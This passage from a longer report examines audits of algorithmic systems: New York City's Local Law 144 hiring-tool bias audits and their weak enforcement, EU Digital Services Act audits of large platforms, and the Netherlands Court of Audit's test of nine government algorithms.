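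In the earlier example, suppose the 28% came from 28 women selected out of 100, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 28 ÷ 150, or 18.7%, if the tool rejected them all, and 78 ÷ 150, or 52%, if it selected them all. With the men's rate fixed at 40%, the impact ratio could be from 0.47 to 1.30. The published 0.70 would be compatible with severe bias against women or with a preference for them.

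These limits are deliberately extreme because they assume that the missing people all belong to one group, which is unlikely. Under that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Auditors could narrow the range further by reporting how many of the missing applicants the tool selected. In the example, if it selected 17 of the 50, the women's ratio would lie between about 0.53 and 0.96. The law requires auditors to report how many people are missing, but not how many of them the tool selected.

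The audits therefore support very few conclusions about discrimination. A ratio based on other companies' applicants, with half of them missing, cannot show whether an employer discriminates, whether the ratio is 0.95 or 0.75. Some companies drew conclusions anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases". One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

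### The State Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the fuller accounts of the audit come from firms that would gain if employers feared stricter enforcement. One is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The other is by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers. The two accounts agree on the main findings.

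The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These are only potential because nobody has fully investigated them. According to Timko and Schmidt, they concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who did them, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

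The department chose the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled. These outside groups had done the regulator's searching for free. The method of selection matters at least as much as what the department missed, because an employer that had published nothing could not be on such a list. The department was checking companies that had at least tried to comply, so even a flawless review would have missed the employers that had ignored the law.

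The department that enforces the law was supposed to learn of other violations through complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department's website also did not clearly explain how to file such a complaint.

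The department received few real complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports a total of two for the period, though it is an AI-assisted local news article and so a weak source. That total is consistent with Mayuga's testimony that the department had not received a significant number, but not with Timko and Schmidt's statement that many complaints were left unresolved.

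The department also did not draw fully on the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised it on writing the rules and had an arrangement to give it technical assistance with enforcement. DLA Piper writes that the department did not consult the office when deciding whether companies might have broken the law, and did not use its own formal "Enforcement Workbook". Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that it made too little use of the office when judging whether a tool fell under the law, even though the department acknowledged its limited technical ability.

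### The department's answer

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, train staff, track each complaint to its outcome, consult the technology office, check that audits are renewed each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complained or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might review some.

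According to Timko and Schmidt, the department gave two reasons: its resources were limited, and it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The first is fair, because the council had given it a new area to regulate without new funding. The second is weak, because the department had looked only at companies that published audits and, for the rest, relied on a helpline that lost three-quarters of test calls.

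The department has changed since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

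So far there is little sign of this for Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt's August 2026 summary of the law describes no fines or rule changes since the Comptroller's audit. Levine publicizes the department's work energetically, so he would probably have announced a first major case. The AI rule that the department proposed in October 2026 covers customer service rather than hiring. It would require companies to disclose when that service is automated and let people speak to a human, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

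New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill from May, would create an office of AI oversight within the department, with an online portal for complaints. The portal would fix the misdirected calls but would still depend on people to complain. The council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees.

Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit. Its law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices to applicants and employees, though courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. Cunningham and Witt do not explain the choice. Keeping the notice requirement is odd given the evidence from New York, where the Cornell students found even fewer notices than audits.

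### How much expertise would have helped

Lack of expertise explains part of the gap between the one problem the department found and the 17 the Comptroller's staff found in the same companies' material. A reader has to understand sampling to object to a ratio based on pooled records, and one without training might not notice that randomly generated scores provide no information about a tool. But the Comptroller's staff audit government agencies of every sort and are presumably not specialists in hiring algorithms. A checklist is enough to establish whether an employer has posted its audit, renewed it on time and given the date of first use. For harder questions, the department was short of in-house expertise, but it also failed to consult the city's technology office.

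Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of the defects they found to employers or auditors breaking the rules. The rules permit pooling, the use of test data and the median, and the omission of small groups. A specialist at the department might have recognized problems in an audit but would still have had to accept it if it followed the rules.

The council is only partly to blame for this wording. The department wrote the detailed rules, including the narrow reading of "substantially assist", after two rounds of public comment in which industry lobbied over the definition. Expertise might have been most valuable at that stage. A statistician could have pointed out in 2022 that employers seldom use the median as their cut-off, and the department could have added one sentence requiring auditors to use the employer's actual cut-off.

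Relying on complaints was a separate mistake that technical staff would not have corrected. Applicants normally learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice. If an employer breaks the law by sending no notice, applicants are unlikely to know they have a reason to complain, so the worst violations are the least likely to be reported. Even an applicant who suspects that a tool was used cannot know how much weight the recruiters gave its score, and so cannot know whether the law applied to her.

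Sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for a complaint before investigating. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not empower it to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows it to act without a complaint, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department's own review of 32 companies suggests that it could at least check for compliance without a complaint. It needs no special powers to read public websites, send test applications, or write to employers, as Consumer Reports did.

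The largest unknown is still how many employers use a covered tool and have published nothing. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, so that no one would have to search careers pages for audits. Registration alone would not catch an employer that considers its tool exempt, so Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Until the definition changes, an investigator testing a claim like the one made by 23 of the 26 employers must find out how recruiters actually use the scores. The investigator could learn most of this by interviewing recruiters and requesting their instructions.

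## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

Like New York's audit law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, makes large platforms pay for a yearly audit and publish it. New York's law gives the city no power to act on a bad result, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can follow up on a DSA audit and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

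The audit duty covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission's list includes Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, AliExpress and Pornhub. The Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Many of these services run recommender systems, AI systems that choose which posts, videos or products each person sees. Users can see only their own feeds, and only the company has records of what it showed everyone. Publishing a description of the system would not supply those records, so the act also gives an auditor inside access and lets a regulator see more than the public does.

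### From risk assessment to published report

Each year a platform first identifies the "systemic risks" that its service creates, including those from its algorithms. Under the act, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The platform must then take measures against these risks. It must also make an extra assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical impact on them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) gives TikTok's withdrawal of a rewards programme from the EU as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks this step.

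The platform next hires an auditor at its own expense. The auditor must be independent and technically competent, and the platform must give it all relevant data, including data on algorithms, which can amount to white-box access. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty in the act, and recommends a remedy wherever the opinion is not "positive". The platform responds in an "audit implementation report", where it can decline a recommendation if it gives reasons.

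Finally, the platform publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its response to the audit. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but the Commission receives the complete ones.

### What the auditors concluded

Platforms published the first reports at the end of 2024 and the second a year later, and the third began to appear in late 2026. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in KPMG's journal Compact, gives the best summary of the audit opinions. KPMG has an interest in making the audits look worthwhile, but anyone can check the article's counts against the published reports.

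| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports published | 19 | 21 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |
| Platforms with a negative opinion | 18 | 19 |

The last two rows are compatible because each audit covers dozens of duties. If an auditor examines 60 duties and 6% of the opinions are negative, the platform has failed three or four. Some of these failures are small. In the audit of its Play app store, Google (2025) distinguishes duties it did not comply with from duties it complied with only in part, and both count as negative.

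Platforms must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. This was the duty platforms most often failed in the second round. KPMG found a negative opinion on it in 43% of the reports, or about 9 of the 21.

The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% may reflect better compliance. However, the three percentages for each round add up to 100%, so duties on which the auditor gave no opinion were apparently left out of the calculation. If so, the share of negative opinions falls when an auditor gives no opinion on a failure, as well as when a platform fixes one.

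The auditors also used different methods. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the narrow duty to let influencers label their paid posts, and found that the audit reports documented compliance in very different ways. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified what platforms disclose about themselves. Two positive opinions on the same duty may therefore rest on different amounts of checking.

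### The first audit of Facebook

EY's first audit of Facebook has most of the weaknesses that critics find in the other audits. Holznagel (2025) examines it in detail in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating the platform over them. These provisions included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect children and give researchers access to public data. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence that contradicted EY's own, so it could not confidently reach a conclusion. KPMG gave no opinion on six provisions for TikTok for similar reasons. Both firms were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group. In the first round of audits, they withheld opinions on the systemic risk duties of four platforms: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

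Holznagel finds no basis for this in the act and notes that EY itself reported full cooperation from Facebook's owner, Meta. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, but it would justify only a warning that the Commission may know more. Auditors instead withhold their opinion on exactly the duties that the Commission has reason to worry about.

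EY also avoided deciding what the law means. The act uses vague words, such as "timely" and "frequently", that an auditor has to define before it can test compliance. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's report quotes each duty and adds Meta's definition where there is one. For example, Facebook defines a "timely" answer to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. If an auditor accepts that definition, a platform that always answers in 71 hours passes, even if a court would consider anything over a day too slow.

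In the auditors' defence, the Commission's detailed rules tell them to define their criteria using information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this lets auditors use a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree if they interpreted the act themselves, and he would welcome that as a way of working out what the act requires.

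The tests EY describes were modest. To check whether Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY inspected one submission and confirmed that Facebook had sent an automatic receipt. If Facebook failed to send 5% of its receipts, a single test would miss the problem 95% of the time. A hundred independent tests would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Evaluators of an earlier German law on online content had already sent platforms large numbers of reports to see what happened.

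Large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save users' choice of this feed, so they had to keep making it. EY did not mention this as a problem, although anyone with a phone and an account could have checked it without technical training.

The audit did make some useful facts public, including the previously undisclosed number of violations at which Facebook treats someone as "frequently" posting illegal content. The threshold is seven in a year, after which Facebook blocks the account's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient.

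### No opinion on the algorithms

An auditor's inside access should matter most for recommender systems. Yet in its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce the biases of their programmers. Holznagel argues that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms.

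EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommendation system and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched the ones YouTube describes to the public. No one could have verified this published claim without that access. But a system that matches its public description can still recommend harmful videos to children.

To test whether a platform's recommender system leads children to videos about self-harm, an auditor might set up several hundred test accounts with the ages and interests of typical 13-year-olds, have them watch what the system suggests, and count how many reach such videos within an hour. The auditor could then ask the company to run the same accounts with a different ranking formula. The results would be hard to judge, because nobody has settled how many such videos would be too many. The detailed rules require tests of algorithms only when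 the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel cannot see how an auditor could lack such doubts after years of reporting by journalists, researchers and whistleblowers.

Auditors mostly checked paperwork. They confirmed that a platform had a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. The improvements they asked for were usually procedural too. For example, the auditors of Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

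Clearer standards from the regulator might help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that by the third round most companies were comparing their practices with these guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten their privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and gave Pornhub a negative opinion on protecting minors for the second year running. The guidelines do not fully explain FTI's decision, because it had been stricter than its competitors from the start.

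### How X changed its auditor

FTI also carried out the first audit of X, the social network formerly called Twitter. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still gave opinions on the duties under investigation. X was the only platform in the first round to receive negative opinions on systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said that it had assessed the data risks separately, but did not provide that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought it should also have considered the harm from leaving the posts up.

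X declined to follow the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, legal uncertainty and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. As a result, X's latest audit no longer included the negative opinions, and X had not needed to fix anything to remove them.

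Changing auditors is legal, and other EU rules require companies to do it periodically so that auditors don't become too close to their clients. Of the 19 platforms audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. But the other auditors could see that a strict one had been replaced. Albert asks whether the system has already been captured. One case can't settle that, but it shows how easily a platform can replace a critical auditor when it chooses and pays its own. Economists have tested the effects of this arrangement in field experiments.

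### Data for researchers

The act also gives academics a separate way to examine platforms. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 28 October 2025, "vetted researchers" studying a systemic risk have also been able to apply for data that is not public. They could use this data to answer some of the questions about recommender systems that auditors have left open. Platforms constantly run A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to two versions of a feature. Researchers have asked for the data from these tests, which might show whether a change in ranking increased the spread of falsehoods.

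Researchers may apply through the national regulator in their own country, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, decides the application. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's notes on a conference talk, lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests, and show that they cannot get the data elsewhere. They also need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and strong security. They must submit a separate application for each platform they want to study.

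Applicants also have to guess what data to request, since they cannot see what a platform holds. The act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes those published so far as highly superficial.

In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team recounts applying to study TikTok on the day the system opened. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. About 80 working days after the team applied, the Irish regulator told it that it had failed five of seven conditions, including proof of its independence from commercial interests and its security arrangements. The regulator met its deadline, and strict conditions are reasonable for data about millions of people. But if a team this well prepared fails most of them, less experienced applicants have little chance without help.

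Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access. Bruns's notes still showed no approvals in September. After almost a year, the new access route had produced guidance and experience of applying, but no known findings about a platform.

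### The decision against X

The older right to public data has had more effect, because the Commission has enforced it. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the act. Two of the three breaches concerned outsiders' ability to inspect the platform, and the third concerned the blue checkmarks that X sold to users.

Large platforms must keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements they show. The Commission found that X's repository was unreliable and not transparent enough. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that these flaws kept researchers and campaign groups from examining potential threats effectively. Someone tracing a series of fraudulent investment advertisements, for instance, needs to find all of them and see who paid for them.

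The Commission also found that X had failed to give researchers the access to public data that the act requires. Researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and X's application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to address these two breaches.

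The fine was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025), and came two years after the investigation opened. The Commission left X's systemic risks for later. The breaches it did punish were probably easier to prove. An official can show that an archive does not work by trying to use it, but it is much harder to show that a recommender system endangers elections.

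Punishing X did not make the repositories of different platforms comparable. In November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026), where the national regulators meet, welcomed the Commission's promise to draft guidelines for making the repositories' structure more uniform. The board was particularly concerned about fraudulent advertising.

### How the Commission gets its expertise

Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement*, reported that the Commission's enforcement unit for the act had about 81 staff in 2024 and was looking to hire 60 more. Filling every post would give it about 141 people, or about six for each of the 23 services due for an audit in the second round. Many of the staff are lawyers and policy officers. The EU's AI Act has separate enforcement staff.

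For technical questions, the unit can turn to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission launched in April 2023. According to the centre's *About ECAT* (2026), it provides scientific and technical expertise for enforcement and does its own research on the effects of platforms' algorithms. Investigators can therefore consult specialists who are not paid by a platform. New York's department could also consult a technology office, but made too little use of it.

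The Commission can also order a platform to explain its algorithms, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor compliance. It could have them run the test with 13-year-olds' accounts, rather than rely on the platform's auditor to think of it.

Platforms pay for much of this supervision through a yearly fee. The act caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that earned €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. This arrangement is better than the one for audits, which platforms also pay for, because a platform can switch to a more lenient auditor but cannot replace the Commission as its supervisor.

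The Commission is exposed to political pressure despite its money and expertise. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), published by the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, warns that the Commission is under pressure to relax enforcement to avoid US retaliation. It proposes moving some of the Commission's powers to an independent agency.

### A formality or a record to act on

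Albert thinks the audits add very little on systemic risk and may make matters worse by turning a difficult question into a checklist. The platforms' own assessments partly support his view. EPD, a democracy organisation, and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the first two rounds and found no meaningful change in how platforms describe threats to elections and public debate. Platforms still mostly blamed outsiders rather than their own design. According to Scott and Jahangir, X did something similar in 2026. It acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating it over images from its own chatbot, Grok.

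Others see the reports as groundwork. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called the first round the most comprehensive and independent analysis of large platforms so far. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, predicted that the reports would form the basis of major enforcement actions, although few non-experts had read them. Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators spent a year identifying the most common risks in the reports.

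The best evidence for this view is the €550 million fine the Commission has since imposed on AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace. In a statement quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission faulted the company for not properly evaluating whether it had enough staff to review illegal products, and for inadequately assessing how its recommender and advertising systems helped such products spread. Because the act required AliExpress to assess its risks, the Commission could fine it for doing so badly without first proving how much harm each algorithm had caused.

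The auditor's contribution is less clear. KPMG had withheld its opinion on AliExpress's systemic risk duties in the first round of audits because the Commission was investigating. The fine is therefore better evidence for requiring risk assessments than for requiring audits of them. FTI's audits of X and Pornhub show that an auditor can contribute, but neither platform changed its approach because of them.

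A record is also useful only if the regulator has time to act on it. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. It had finished three of the investigations, two with binding promises from the platform and one with the fine on X.

Outside readers may now be able to review more of the reports themselves. Scott and Jahangir's article comes with a searchable library of the reports, which anyone can connect to an AI assistant to find passages with page numbers. The search matches exact words, so it can miss a risk that a company describes differently, and it cannot provide findings on anything auditors never tested. But the library makes checking whether a platform has repeated last year's assessment or quietly dropped a promise much easier.

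The European Commission began collecting views for its evaluation of the act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* singles out provisions including complaint handling and codes of conduct, but not the audits.

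## The Netherlands Court of Audit's examination of nine government algorithms

Dutch ministries cannot choose their state auditor, the Netherlands Court of Audit, whereas platforms choose and pay the auditors who examine them under the Digital Services Act. The Court is a generalist and has no separate AI law to give it powers. The Dutch Government Accounts Act lets it inspect the records it needs at ministries and at outside bodies with statutory tasks, such as the police. In 2022 it used this access to examine nine algorithms that the government was using.

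In practice, the auditors used their access to read documents, conduct interviews and look at the models. The right to see records did not help when an organisation had none. In an earlier trial of its method, the Court found that some officials could not show how their supplier protected an algorithm, because they had assumed it did and never checked. In another case, the organisation had not stored the data, in order to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check it afterwards.

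### Writing the test

The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote one and published it in January 2021. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes the process, which began with the Court's staff asking ministries which algorithms they used to predict events or prescribe decisions. One ministry's completed questionnaire (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Vragenlijst Zicht op Algoritmes*) lists a decision tree that helps to award heritage grants and calculates their size. The ministries reported 86 algorithms, 29 of which made decisions automatically. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its algorithms, and some said the Court's questions were their first step towards one.

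Officials also used the same words to mean different things. In September 2020 the Court and three government bodies brought together 30 experts from inside and outside central government to clarify the terminology. The Court then combined requirements from privacy law, standards for IT management and security, and research on machine learning. It tested them on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommends applications for extra checks, a system that detects unusual objects, and facial recognition for entry to a building. The Court found fairly similar risks across the three algorithms, although officials at three ministries had said general standards would not work.

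| Part of the framework | What it covers | One question for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Goals, responsibilities, risks and contracts | Have you recorded agreements with the outside parties that do some of the work? |
| Model and data | Design, data quality and performance | How do you compare input with output to make sure that processing is correct and complete? |
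| Privacy | Use of personal data | Do you collect only the personal data you need? |
| Information security | Access, changes and back-ups | Do you adjust access rights as soon as an employee leaves or changes jobs? |
| Ethics | Human autonomy, harm, fairness and explanation | How do you make sure that your modelling choices do not create bias? |

Instead of listing ethics questions separately, the Court labels questions in the other four parts with the ethical principle they serve. The question about bias, for example, is one of the 24 about the model and data.

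The results suggest that the Court's framework was not an easy test, even though the Court had consulted the organisations it would later audit. Six of the nine algorithms failed, and the framework had been public for more than a year when the Court published its findings. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article for state auditors in other countries, presents the framework as a practical contribution in a field with few guidelines.

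### The nine algorithms

The Court wanted a mixture of policy areas and techniques, and it chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought most likely to have problems. The failure rate of six in nine therefore cannot be generalized to all government algorithms. The Court considered only algorithms in use, so it did not examine the benefits office's notorious risk model, which had been out of use since 2020.

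The results are in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022).

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | No way to verify the supplier's software |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses the risk of businesses' applications for Covid-19 support | Failed | IT controls |
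| Benefits office | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed | Several, including no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed | Several, including poor agreements with its IT provider |
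| Driver testing office | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to possible problems with welfare payments | Passed | |

The organisation explained what it did about each risk in the framework and supplied evidence. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, asked the organisation to comment, and then rated the safeguard again. If a safeguard was ineffective, they treated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any one of 12 main elements, such as back-ups.

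The Court tested the algorithms' safeguards but did not calculate error profiles, so a pass does not mean that an algorithm is accurate. The Benefits Intelligence Agency, which passed, compares government records and alerts a municipality if, for example, someone on welfare also appears to receive benefits from another municipality. When members of parliament asked how often its alerts were correct, the government replied that it had no figures, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022).

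### How much expertise the auditors needed

Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, including all three that passed. The two complex ones were the passport software, which analyses images, and the police system, which learns from data. Ordinary audit skills were enough to find most of the failures, even in those two.

All six organisations that failed had gaps in basic IT management and did not know whether only authorised employees could see the data or change the algorithm. An auditor who can check who may approve a payment can check this too, and the Court had been criticising government IT management for years. Auditors also need no knowledge of machine learning to ask for a privacy impact assessment and find that the police and the passport office had not done one. The police had also collected nationality data they did not use, which auditors can discover by comparing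 the data an organisation receives with the model's inputs.

Even the finding on bias required little technical work. The Court asked organisations for evidence that they had checked for bias and found that most had not, so it could not rule out that some of the algorithms were biased. To find out, someone would have had to compare results across groups, as the journalists did in Rotterdam.

More expertise helps a reader see why a missing check matters. The police system makes its forecasts partly from past crime, so it could inherit the biases of past patrols, much as a welfare model can inherit those of past investigators. The Court pointed out this risk but did not measure it. The police say they guard against it by relying mainly on crimes reported by citizens rather than on officers' observations. This reduces the risk, but citizens' reports can be biased too, as the justice minister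 acknowledged in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Rekenkamer waarschuwt voor mogelijke 'vooringenomenheid bij politie-algoritmes'* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022).

In 2020 the state auditors of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, to help prepare for that harder kind of work. Its catalogue of audit questions covers a model's planning, data, development and daily use. The guide advises that auditors need to understand common programming languages if they want to test a model themselves, but need only a good grasp of how machine learning works for a less thorough audit.

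The police system also shows what expert review can add to publication. In April 2021 the police responded to a freedom of information request by releasing the system's variables and pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps). The justice inspectorate had read the actual code that year and found it clear, and students and doctoral researchers had done more than ten studies of the system. A reader of the pseudocode could examine how the forecasts worked but could not learn who could alter the program or whether the police regularly tested it for bias.

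The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit is similar, but it checked how a city department enforced a law, while the Dutch auditors examined their government's own algorithms.

### Passport photographs and traffic fines

When someone applies for a Dutch passport, an official and a software program both check the photograph. The software uses contrasts between pixels, among other things, to check whether the head is the right size and in the centre, and whether the eyes are level. The official then decides whether to accept the photograph and can overrule the software.

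An outside supplier developed and maintained this software. The supplier's contract with the National Office for Identity Data contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, and the office did not know which variables the software used. The office therefore could not check whether the software still worked properly, or whether it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others.

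The office argued in Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022) that the software examines features of the photograph and does not try to identify anyone. This does not rule out bias, because a program that looks for contrasts could still work less well for some faces or hairstyles. The office also said that no citizen or passport desk had complained. That is weak evidence, because when an official rejects a photograph, the applicant has little reason to suspect the software.

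The office could have looked for bias without the supplier's code. When an official accepts a photograph against the software's advice, the government keeps the photograph and the official's reason for 16 years. As an inexpensive first step, an auditor could sample these cases and check whether some groups appear unusually often. The sample would miss photographs that officials wrongly rejected because they trusted the software.

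The Central Judicial Collection Agency also depends on another organisation, the national vehicle authority. When a camera catches a speeding car, the agency sends the number plate to the authority, which returns the registered keeper's name and address so that the agency can send the fine. Here the auditors found a written agreement on the quality of the authority's service and regular monitoring of availability, performance and faults. The agency also had its access rights, software changes and back-ups under control.

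The comparison is a little unfair to the passport office, because looking up an address is much easier than judging a photograph. But the office could have negotiated a better contract no matter how complicated the software was. The Court does not report how many fines went to the wrong address, so its evidence for the pass shows that the agency would probably notice such errors, not that they are rare.

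### The risks of switching an algorithm off

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) also warned that withdrawing an algorithm carries risks. It gave two examples, neither of them among the nine. One was a risk model that the benefits office had used to choose which applications its staff should check. The office stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, and the data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Without the model, the office needed more people to check applications.

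The Social Insurance Bank had tested software that warned municipalities of possible misuse of personal care budgets, which people use to buy their own care. The trial was promising, but the health minister stopped it because national use would require a change in the law. More than a year after the minister had expected to decide on that change, there was still no decision. Meanwhile, the organisations that award the budgets had more manual work and fewer warnings.

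The government later backed the argument with figures from the Covid-19 support scheme. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency handled 722,000 requests with the help of its risk model and decided 71% of them within three weeks. It estimated that doing this without the model would have taken more than 400 extra full-time staff in the busiest weeks, or about 252,000 hours of work in total.

These figures come from the agency that wanted to keep the model, and they measure speed rather than accuracy. The Court had found that the agency did not analyse differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it was unclear whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications. The warning is still reasonable. Amsterdam's return to biased caseworkers is another example of the harm that withdrawing an algorithm can do. That risk is a reason to plan for a replacement,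 but the benefits model shows that it cannot justify keeping an unlawful algorithm.

### What the organisations did afterwards

The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, responded before the Court published its report. She asked the departments to have their own chief information officers and privacy officers judge whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed them. She concluded from their replies that it was, and all six stayed in use. These officers worked for the departments responsible for the algorithms, so their judgement was not independent.

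Some organisations fixed problems quickly. The passport office carried out the missing privacy assessment and set requirements for its supplier. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency said it had solved its privacy problem and taken extra measures to address three other findings. The police stopped accepting some of the data they did not need.

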